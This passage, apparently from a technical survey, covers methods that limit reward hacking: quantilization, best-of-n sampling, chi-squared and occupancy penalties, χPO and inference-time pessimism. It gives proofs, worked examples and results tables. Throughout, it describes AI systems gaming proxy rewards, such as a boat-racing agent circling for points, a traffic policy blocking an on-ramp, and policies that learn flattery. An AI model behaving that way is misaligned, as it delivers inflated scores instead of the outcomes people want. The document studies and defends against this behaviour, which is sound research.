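- The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them.
- High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. By the third assumption, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states should qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupted one is at most ε/(1 − δ). The average true reward is therefore at least

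δ·(1 − ε/(1 − δ))

This is largest at δ = 1 − √ε, where the regret per time step is at most 1 − (1 − √ε)². That limit is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupted and 0.19 if 1% are. An agent that simply maximises the observed reward can have a regret close to 1.

In the previous section's terms, the base policy here is a uniform choice of state. No state becomes more than 1/√ε times as likely as under this base policy, or about 32 times when ε is 0.1%. Unlike a base policy built from human behaviour, a uniform choice gives more weight to a corrupted state that has many slight variations.

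Whether an agent randomises over actions or states also matters. Suppose that 1 action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a single corrupted state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that randomises over actions will almost always end up in the corrupted state, while a quantilizing agent that randomises over the two states has an even chance of picking the good one.

In most environments an agent cannot earn a high reward by staying still, so Everitt and colleagues also define a general version that chooses among policies. It samples among policies that earn their reward in separate sets of states, because if it sampled from all high-reward policies, many of them might get their reward from the same corrupted state. The researchers describe this version as unsuitable for practical use, since it has to estimate the value of every policy, and its guarantee can be weak.

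They tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The comparison agents used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a softmax variant that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column is the calculated reward for an agent that chooses evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupted tile.

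| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupted tile. The quantilizing agents earned far more with two or four goal tiles, close to what an even choice would give. With one goal tile, agents with the two higher thresholds earned much less than an even choice would give. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, probably because an agent that settles on one tile earns either 0.9 or nothing. The regret bound assumes that high rewards are common, which isn't true in this grid, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test the bound.

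Everitt and colleagues expect quantilization to work well when honest strategies score almost as highly as reward hacks. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizing agent could accept the lower score and choose from a large range of winning strategies.

Carey's experiments used more complex tasks and had mixed results. They tested q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds. As q fell, the proxy reward rose on Mountain Car and Hopper, as it should, but showed no clear trend on Video Pinball. The networks trained for Video Pinball therefore do not seem to have behaved like quantilizers, so their failure to beat imitation is weak evidence against the theory.

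### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling returns a response y only if at least one of its n draws from the base policy produces y, and the probability of that is at most n·π0(y). No response is therefore more than n times as likely as under the base policy, so the quantilizer's cost bound applies with 1/q = n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves the corresponding KL bound of log n and the sharper bound given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n. The sharper bound is exact when scores are continuous and too high when a few responses have large probabilities.

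Best-of-n does not cut off low-scoring responses as sharply as a quantilizer does. For large n, about 63% of its responses come from the top 1/n of the base policy's distribution, and the rest rank lower. In the original three-answer example, best-of-10 still gives the ordinary answer 35% of the time, because that is how often none of the ten draws is better.

| n | O | G | H | Average U | Average V |
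|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 27 | 5.8% | 91.5% | 2.7% | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.86 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 6.69 | −2.79 |

With n = 10 the true reward is 0.59, compared with 0.94 for the 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same cap. Drawing more responses and choosing at random among the best few comes closer to a quantilizer. If we draw 100 and pick one of the top ten at random, the cap is still 10 and the true reward rises to 0.82, but each answer takes ten times as much computation.

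All of these results are far better than the 0.095 that the best KL penalty achieves, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses. The hack's proxy reward of 10 has the same effect as 1.1 would, so heavy-tailed scores cannot give the hack any additional advantage. The hidden cost can still be heavy-tailed.

The compute needed for sampling also limits how far best-of-n can move outputs from the base model. Matching the 20-nat budget in Cohen and colleagues' experiment would take more than a billion samples per response. Developers can remove this limit by training a model to imitate the best-of-n outputs. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, but the trained model keeps to that cap only to the extent that it imitates accurately. Repeating the procedure also multiplies the caps, so three rounds of best-of-10, each starting from the previous model, could make a response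 1,000 times as likely.

### Tuning n and softening the choice

In the example, the true reward peaks at n = 27 and falls below the base policy's once n reaches 164. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. With more draws, the winning response is more likely to be one the proxy overrates.

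They state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose we add a fourth answer to the example, with a base probability of one in a million, the highest proxy reward and a true reward of 100, and reduce the hack's probability by the same amount. As n grows, the average true reward rises to about 0.78, falls to about −4.5 near n = 4,000 and then climbs towards 100. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises, as it does in the three-answer example.

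Khalaf and colleagues study two softer versions of best-of-n:

- *Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and returns each with a probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 it is the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.
- *Best-of-Poisson* makes the number of draws random, at 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the best.

The likelihood ratio is at most n for soft best-of-n and at most μ + 1 for best-of-Poisson, by the same argument as before. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson is almost the same as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Its divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 nats higher for equal proxy reward.

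This near-equivalence depends on the uniform scores, so it is consistent with the KL penalty's poor results in the example. Replacing each score with its percentile under the base policy makes any scores roughly uniform, and a KL penalty applied to percentiles can no longer give extreme scores extreme weight. In the three-answer example, with ties broken at random, a penalty of β = 0.1 on percentiles gives a true reward of 0.57, about the same as best-of-10. Conversely, soft best-of-n on raw scores approaches the ordinary KL solution with β = 1/λ when it uses many draws, and is then just as prone to reward hacking.

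To choose the settings, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the setting at which a small change no longer affects the average true reward. For best-of-n, with r(u) as the true reward at percentile u, the condition is

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

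In the three-answer example, the solution is about 27.5, which agrees with the best whole number in the table. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the returned responses, at which point selecting more strongly for the proxy brings no further gain.

HedgeTune needs true scores for at least a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for routine use. Rare hacks are again a problem, because if the calibration sample misses them, the true reward will appear to keep rising with n.

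Their first experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When this reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. In a second experiment, they trained proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then tested the methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When the true reward under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and stayed there. When selecting for a higher proxy score always lowered the true reward, the best λ was zero. They chose the best settings in these experiments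 using the gold scores, so the results show how much tuning can gain when designers have a reliable way to score responses.

Other recent work changes the selection rule or the measure of success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of standard best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows. It also reports that accuracy keeps improving in a version based on *pessimism*, which means trusting a score less when there is little evidence for it. Later sections cover other variants that use the chi-squared divergence or the Wasserstein distance.

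Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by *win rate*, how often a response beats a comparison response. They argue that win rate matches how developers train and evaluate reward models more closely than average true reward does. Best-of-n can still lead to reward hacking by this measure, but they propose a variant that provably prevents it while keeping the best possible statistical performance. They also prove that earlier alternatives are suboptimal for win rate.

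A win rate measures how often a response is worse, but not how much worse it is. In the three-answer example, best-of-164 beats the base policy in about 81% of comparisons, counting ties as half, even though best-of-164 has a slightly lower average true reward. Win rate is a reasonable measure when bad responses are only disappointing, but average true reward is more informative when a single hack can do serious harm.

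## Chi-squared and other f-divergence penalties

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling restrain extreme scores by using only the ranking of responses. A chi-squared penalty still takes account of how large the scores are, but extreme ones have far less influence than under a KL penalty. Training maximises

E_π[U] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π0)

The factor of ½ is a convention that simplifies the solution.

### Linear and exponential reweighting

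Suppose training has found the best policy under some f-divergence penalty. Moving a little probability from one response to another then cannot improve the objective. The move changes the proxy reward by the difference in U, and it changes the penalty by β times the difference in f′(w), where f′ is the slope of f and w is the likelihood ratio. These must balance, so every response that the policy still gives satisfies

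U(y) = β·f′(w(y)) + constant

For KL, f′(w) is log w plus a constant. Each extra unit of proxy reward therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by exp(1/β). For half of chi-squared, f′(w) is w − 1, so each extra unit adds 1/β to the ratio. The full solution is

w(y) = max(0, 1 + (U(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with low enough scores get a probability of exactly zero, which never happens under a KL penalty. If no response reaches zero, λ is the base policy's average proxy reward.

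If scores lie between 0 and R, the chi-squared solution never makes a response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as before. Under KL, the limit is exp(R/β). When R is 20 times β, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

The difference also matters for heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier catastrophic Goodhart example, where the reward has a tail of 1/t², the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100. This is because the likelihood ratio above the threshold grows as fast as the policy's chance of exceeding it shrinks.

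More generally, the penalised objective can exceed its value at the base policy by at most Var(U)/(2β), where Var(U) is the variance of the proxy reward under the base policy. The objective therefore has a finite maximum whenever that variance is finite, even if the reward is heavy-tailed, as with a tail that falls off as 1/t³. A 1/t² tail is just heavy enough to make the variance infinite, and a policy that favours high scores at many thresholds at once can still raise the objective without limit.

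### The three-answer example

In the running example, a chi-squared penalty gives these results:

| β | O | G | H | Likelihood ratio of H | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 80.2% | 18.7% | 1.1% | 11 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 41.0% | 54.0% | 5.0% | 50 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.109 | 0% | 90.8% | 9.2% | 92 | 1.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 81.2% | 18.8% | 188 | 2.69 | −0.13 |
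| 0.009 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 10 | −5 |

The best β, about 0.109, gives a true reward of 0.45. The best KL penalty gives 0.095 and the best quantilizer gives 0.94. Doubling the odds of the good answer against the ordinary one multiplies the hack's odds by 11, compared with 1,024 under KL. The quantilizer does better because it raises the probabilities of the good answer and the hack by the same factor.

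The solution also shows when a chi-squared penalty helps. As long as every response keeps some probability, w is a linear function of U, and the covariance formula from earlier gives the gain in true reward exactly:

E_π[V] − E_π0[V] = Cov_π0(U, V)/β

Training raises the true reward if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the base policy. Here their covariance is 0.039, so lowering β keeps raising the true reward until the ordinary answer's probability reaches zero at β = 0.109. Below that value, the hack can gain probability only by taking it from the good answer.

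This condition can fail easily. If the hack had a base probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, with the good answer correspondingly rarer, the covariance would be negative and no chi-squared penalty would improve on the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer would still reach 0.88. The result is also sensitive to β. Doubling β from 0.109 lowers the true reward to 0.27, and halving β lowers it to −0.04.

A chi-squared penalty handles hacks that are rarer but score higher better than a KL penalty does. For the hack with a proxy reward of 10,000 and a base probability of 1 in 100 million, a KL penalty needed a β above 543 to keep the hack below half of all answers. A chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 limits it to 0.1% of answers and gives a true reward of about 0.99. Under the chi-squared penalty, the hack's share of answers is roughly its base probability times its proxy reward, divided by β, so a higher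 score does little harm if the hack is rarer by a larger factor.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Most work on chi-squared penalties for language models builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method introduced in 2023 that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the KL-optimal policy:

U(y) = β·log w(y) + β·log Z

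Any policy can therefore stand in for a reward model, with β·log w as its *implicit reward*. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term β·log Z, which is the same for both responses to a prompt, cancels. If annotators preferred response a to response b, DPO adjusts the policy to increase

log σ(β·log w(a) − β·log w(b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the logarithm of the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the annotators' choice. Training is like ordinary supervised learning, because the model does not have to write new responses.

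Training on a fixed set of pairs also makes DPO prone to overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows that DPO's loss resembles a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the base policy. Further away, the loss restrains the policy only on responses like those in the data. It can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to responses that no annotator has compared.

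### Other divergences in DPO

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to other f-divergences by replacing log w with f′(w), a method called f-DPO. The method requires f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. Being undefined at zero ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability, which is necessary because the equation relating reward to policy fails for responses with zero probability. These requirements rule out total variation and pure chi-squared.

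Besides KL, the researchers tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, forward KL and three α-divergences, a family that runs from KL to forward KL. Forward KL swaps the two policies, giving KL(π0‖π), and heavily penalises a policy for dropping responses that the base policy gives. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, KL gave the highest alignment accuracy (67.2%) and the least varied text. Forward KL gave the most varied text but the lowest accuracy (54.3%). Jensen–Shannon came close to KL, with 66.8% and slightly more variety, and the α-divergences scored between 57% and 62%.

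A divergence that helps keep outputs varied can be worse at preventing reward hacking, and vice versa. For forward KL, f′(w) is −1/w, which barely changes once w is large, so the penalty does little to stop an already inflated response from becoming even more likely. In the three-answer example at β = 5, the hack makes up 50% of answers under a forward KL penalty and 0.7% under KL. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has mainly used alternative divergences to keep outputs diverse or encourage exploration.

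### χ²-Preference Optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, found a way to use chi-squared in DPO. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), penalises the sum of KL and half of chi-squared. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, so the rearrangement behind DPO still works, while the chi-squared part restrains large likelihood ratios. The only essential change to DPO's loss is to replace log w with

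φ(w) = w + log w

For responses that have become less likely than under the base model, the logarithm changes faster than the linear term, and χPO behaves much like DPO. For responses that have become more likely, the linear term dominates. Suppose the data imply that one response deserves a reward 1 higher than another, β is 0.05, and the worse response keeps its base probability. To represent this difference, DPO would have to make the better response 485 million times as likely as before, while χPO would have to make it only about 18 times as likely.

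In the three-answer example, adding the KL term to the chi-squared penalty cuts the best achievable true reward by about half, to 0.22 at a β of about 0.09. The policy still gives the ordinary answer 14% of the time because, under the combined penalty, that answer's probability cannot fall to zero.

Huang and colleagues describe the chi-squared penalty as a form of pessimism about rewards with little data behind them. Preference data usually come from the base policy, so a response that the base policy rarely gives is also one that annotators have rarely judged. A version of the earlier chi-squared bound limits the resulting error. If ε² is the average squared reward error under the base policy, the average size of the error under a new policy π is at most ε·√C(π), where

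C(π) = E_π[w] = 1 + χ²(π‖π0)

This number is the *coverage coefficient* of π. It is 1 for the base policy and grows as a policy relies more on responses that are rare in the data. In the running example, it is 10.1 for a policy that always gives the good answer and 1,000 for one that always hacks.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

An algorithm has *single-policy concentrability* if the amount of data it needs to compete with a given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. An algorithm without pessimism usually needs data that cover every policy it might choose, because it may choose any response whose reward it has overestimated. For competing with the policy that always gives the good answer, the relevant coefficient is 10.1 for an algorithm with single-policy concentrability and 1,000 for one without pessimism.

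Huang and colleagues prove that χPO has this property. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the true reward of its policy falls short of that of any chosen policy π* by at most a constant times

B·exp(2R)·√(C(π*)·log(N/δ)/n)

Here R is the range of the true reward, B limits the differences in implicit reward, N is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The factor exp(2R) can be very large (about 22,000 for R = 5), so the bound is more useful for showing how the error shrinks with more data than for estimating its size in practice.

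KL lacks this guarantee because no value of β lets the policy follow an accurate reward closely enough while also ignoring errors on rare responses. In one constructed problem with n comparisons, DPO's shortfall decreases only as 1/log n, even with the best β, while χPO's decreases as 1/√n. At these rates, halving the shortfall from its level at 1,000 comparisons would take a total of 4,000 comparisons with χPO and a million with DPO.

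The guarantee covers errors from having too few comparisons. It assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so if annotators consistently overrate flattery, a model trained with χPO learns to flatter. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) relax the assumption slightly. They replace the logarithmic loss, which one wrong label can make arbitrarily large, with a squared loss that cannot exceed 1, and prove guarantees that allow for a share of corrupted labels.

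The right β also depends on the coverage of the target policy, C(π*), which is usually unknown. When β is chosen without knowing it, the bound grows in proportion to C(π*) instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) later proved that single-policy concentrability is also sufficient for a KL penalty if the algorithm first subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from the learned reward. Their result for chi-squared requires neither this correction nor any coverage condition. But they measure success by the penalised objective, and the chi-squared penalty keeps even the policy that maximises this objective close to the base policy. The result therefore doesn't imply that a policy with high true reward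 can be learned without good coverage.

Pessimism is less necessary when annotators can judge new responses during training. For this setting, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, because new labels will correct any that are too high. The paper proves that the algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds, again on the penalised objective, grows only as log T. The proof covers the combination of KL and chi-squared and the divergences in f-DPO, but not pure chi-squared.

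### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They varied β and the number of passes through the training data, and averaged the win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
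| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings for DPO (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates bad settings much better, although its win rate also fell after four passes at the higher β. The comparison somewhat favours χPO, because its penalty adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL penalty and is therefore stronger at the same β. A fuller test would also compare the two methods at equal distances from the base policy.

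Nguyen and colleagues tested χPO with a model of 3 billion parameters. On TL;DR, with a gold reward model as judge and β = 0.01, it was the only one of the existing methods they tried that avoided overoptimisation. On other tasks, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the results were mixed:

| Method | Anthropic dialogue, win rate judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | MT-Bench, score |
|---|---|---|---|
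| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' method | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

χPO was better than DPO on one benchmark and worse on two. At this higher β, overoptimisation is a smaller problem, so there is less for the extra caution to prevent. These benchmarks also measure general quality and don't test for rare, harmful hacks, the kind of error that chi-squared is meant to restrain.

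Likelihood ratios also pose a practical difficulty because they multiply across tokens. If each of 256 tokens becomes just 5% more likely, the response becomes more than 250,000 times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio is only 12.5, but χPO uses the ratio itself. To keep the loss stable, χPO clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards at twice the range of the true reward. Once a pair reaches the limit, it no longer affects training. Nguyen and colleagues' own method multiplies the loss by likelihood ratios and needs clipping for the same reason.

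Other researchers have since used the combined penalty in a version of DPO that also learns from ratings (*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, 2026). A later section covers a 2026 comparison of seven divergences, which gives broader evidence on how chi-squared compares with the alternatives.

### Chi-squared regularisation at inference time

A chi-squared penalty can also guide the choice among sampled responses without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how best-of-n sampling behaves when the reward model is wrong by ε on average (the root of the mean squared error under the base policy). They compare it with a good policy whose coverage coefficient is C. For rewards between 0 and R, and n large enough, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

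R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n

The first term falls as n grows because the sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because best-of-n can make overrated responses up to n times as likely. So n controls both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the proxy.

Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n decreases only as ε^(2/3). Provably, no method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·ε·√C, and InferenceTimePessimism comes within a constant factor of this limit. Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.01 leads to a shortfall of about 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for InferenceTimePessimism.

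InferenceTimePessimism samples from the chi-squared solution in three steps:

1. Draw n responses from the base policy, score them and find the λ for which the likelihood ratios w average 1.
2. Go through a set of n draws and accept each with probability w/M, where M is the largest possible likelihood ratio. Return the first response accepted.
3. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base policy.

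In the three-answer example with β = 0.109, the method always accepts a hack, accepts a good answer 10% of the time and never accepts an ordinary one. It needs about 92 draws on average. With a KL penalty, the number of draws the same procedure needs could grow exponentially with R/β.

Here β controls caution, and n only controls how accurately the method samples the intended distribution. As n grows, the method's true reward in the example approaches 0.45, while best-of-n's approaches −5. More computation can still lower the method's performance somewhat, but not below the guaranteed level. However, best-of-n reaches 0.78 with a well-chosen n of 27, so the new method is mainly useful when designers cannot tell which n is best.

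Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions, using four reward models of increasing size. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model on GSM8K. Standard errors range from about 1 to 2 points.

| Base model | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
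| Phi-3-Mini | best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral-7B | InferenceTimePessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| Mistral-7B | best-of-8,192 | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy below the base model's, but InferenceTimePessimism did not. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-n matched or beat InferenceTimePessimism, with a clear lead on Mistral-7B. If the proxy is accurate, optimising it cautiously loses some of the possible gain.

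The table compares the best β with a fixed, very large n. When the researchers also tuned n, the two methods performed about equally well. They think this is because each answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. A policy that picks evenly among the base model's right answers makes all of them more likely by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in this case. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

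## Penalising the states a policy reaches

Designing a regulariser means choosing a distance and the two distributions it compares. For a single response, the obvious pair is the response probabilities before and after training. For a system that takes many actions in a row, there are two options. An *action-distribution* penalty compares how likely the two policies are to take each action in a given state, then averages the result over the states the trained policy visits. An *occupancy* penalty compares how much time the two policies spend in each state, or how often they take each action there. Kosoy's version of quantilization, which caps the time spent in each state relative to the base policy, is an occupancy method.

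The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)·E_π[Σ γ^t·1(s_t = s and a_t = a)]

where s is a state, a is an action, and the sum runs over time steps t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99, a step 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as the present one. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, so μ_π is a probability distribution, and a policy's average reward is simply the average of the reward under μ_π. The earlier bounds on the reward error therefore still hold, with pairs of states and actions in place of responses.

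### How small changes in actions add up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the difference between action-distribution and occupancy penalties with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the health risk to the patient, but the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. Training on the proxy makes the policy slightly more likely to give slightly less insulin. In any one state, it chooses doses similar to the base policy's, so an action-distribution penalty stays small. Over time, though, the missing insulin adds up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The base policy rarely produces such levels, so an occupancy penalty becomes large.

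### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove their guarantee for proxies that are *r-correlated*, meaning that they have a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They argue that designers usually write a reward with a familiar range of behaviour in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when everyone drives normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes an autonomous car stop permanently on the on-ramp, so that traffic on the highway flows faster while the cars behind it never reach the highway.

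The definition allows the proxy to be badly wrong in states the base policy rarely or never visits. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. In this framework, reward hacking means that a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward then has a variance of 1 − r². By the chi-squared bound, training can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. With ΔU and ΔV for the gains in proxy and true reward, and σ_U and σ_V for their standard deviations under the base policy, rearranging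 gives

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·(ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

This holds for any policy that stays within the base policy's support. Maximising the right-hand side means maximising

E_μπ[U] − λ·√χ²(μ_π‖μ_π0), with λ = σ_U·√(1 − r²)

A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The square root also gives the coefficient λ a natural upper limit. The gain in proxy reward can never exceed σ_U·√χ², so the base policy is the best policy for any λ above σ_U.

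In the three-answer example, r is 0.26 and λ is 0.42. The best policy under this penalty gives the good answer 90.3% of the time and the hack 9.7%, for a true reward of 0.42, compared with the bound's guarantee of at least 0.28. The best quantilizer reaches 0.94, but it is impossible to tell from the correlation alone that the errors are concentrated in one rare answer.

The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of r. If the designers took r to be 0.9, the optimal policy under the penalty would hack every time. They might easily overestimate r, because a sample of answers can miss the hack. The proxy would then match the true reward on every sampled answer, the estimated correlation would be 1, and λ would be zero.

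Even with the correct r, the bound may not guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side never rises above zero. In these problems, part of the variation in reward comes from the starting state, which no policy can change. Designers can still measure the right-hand side after training, and if r is correct, a positive value means the true reward has risen.

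### Why penalties on action probabilities lack this guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no f-divergence between action distributions gives such a guarantee. For any such divergence, any r below 1 and any increasing function that turns the divergence into a penalty, some environment has a policy that improves the penalised objective while lowering the true reward.

The proof uses four states. Two keep the proxy and the true reward correlated, and the policy cannot leave either. The other two are a good state, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and a bad state with the values reversed. The policy's only real choice is whether to leave the good state for the bad one, and it cannot go back. The base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy leaves twice as often. The table shows the results for r = 0.5, with KL as the action divergence.

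| γ | Chance of leaving per step | Gain in proxy reward | Change in true reward | Average action KL | √χ² between state occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 0.080 | −0.080 | 0.0038 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.083 | −0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.083 | −0.083 | 0.000032 | 0.17 |

As the horizon grows, the action penalty shrinks towards zero, while the harm stays about the same and the occupancy penalty does not shrink. In all three rows, √((1 − r²)·χ²) exceeds the gain in proxy reward, so the correlation bound never certifies the new policy.

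The theorem covers only penalties that are fixed before the environment is chosen and that average the divergence over time steps. Designers who know the horizon could instead use the discounted total, which is the average divided by 1 − γ. In the table this total stays between 0.032 and 0.038 nats. It is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so it reflects the change in states. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise monitoring the total divergence. However, a penalty on the total also penalises changes in action that have little effect on which states the system reaches.

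### Chatbots and agents

For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equal for every f-divergence, because training can change only the distribution of responses, not which prompts arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for KL this remains true if each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the discounted sum of the KL divergences over tokens equals the KL divergence between the occupancy measures.

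The equality generally fails when something other than the model influences what happens next, such as a user's reply or the result of a web search. It can also fail when different sequences of actions lead to the same state, as when two sets of edits produce the same file. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expected the choice to become important for language models trained over multi-turn conversations or with tools, but their language-model experiment covers only single responses.

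### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

An action-distribution penalty is easy to compute because a policy gives the probability of each action. Nobody can usually write down an occupancy measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two measures with a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

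1. Run the trained policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions that each produces.
2. Train the discriminator to give a high score d(s, a) to pairs from the trained policy and a low score to pairs from the base policy. With the standard logistic loss, the ideal score is log(μ_π(s, a)/μ_π0(s, a)), so a pair that the trained policy produces ten times as often scores 2.3.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the trained policy's data.
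4. Subtract λ·(exp(d) − 1)/√χ² from the proxy reward of each pair, and update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

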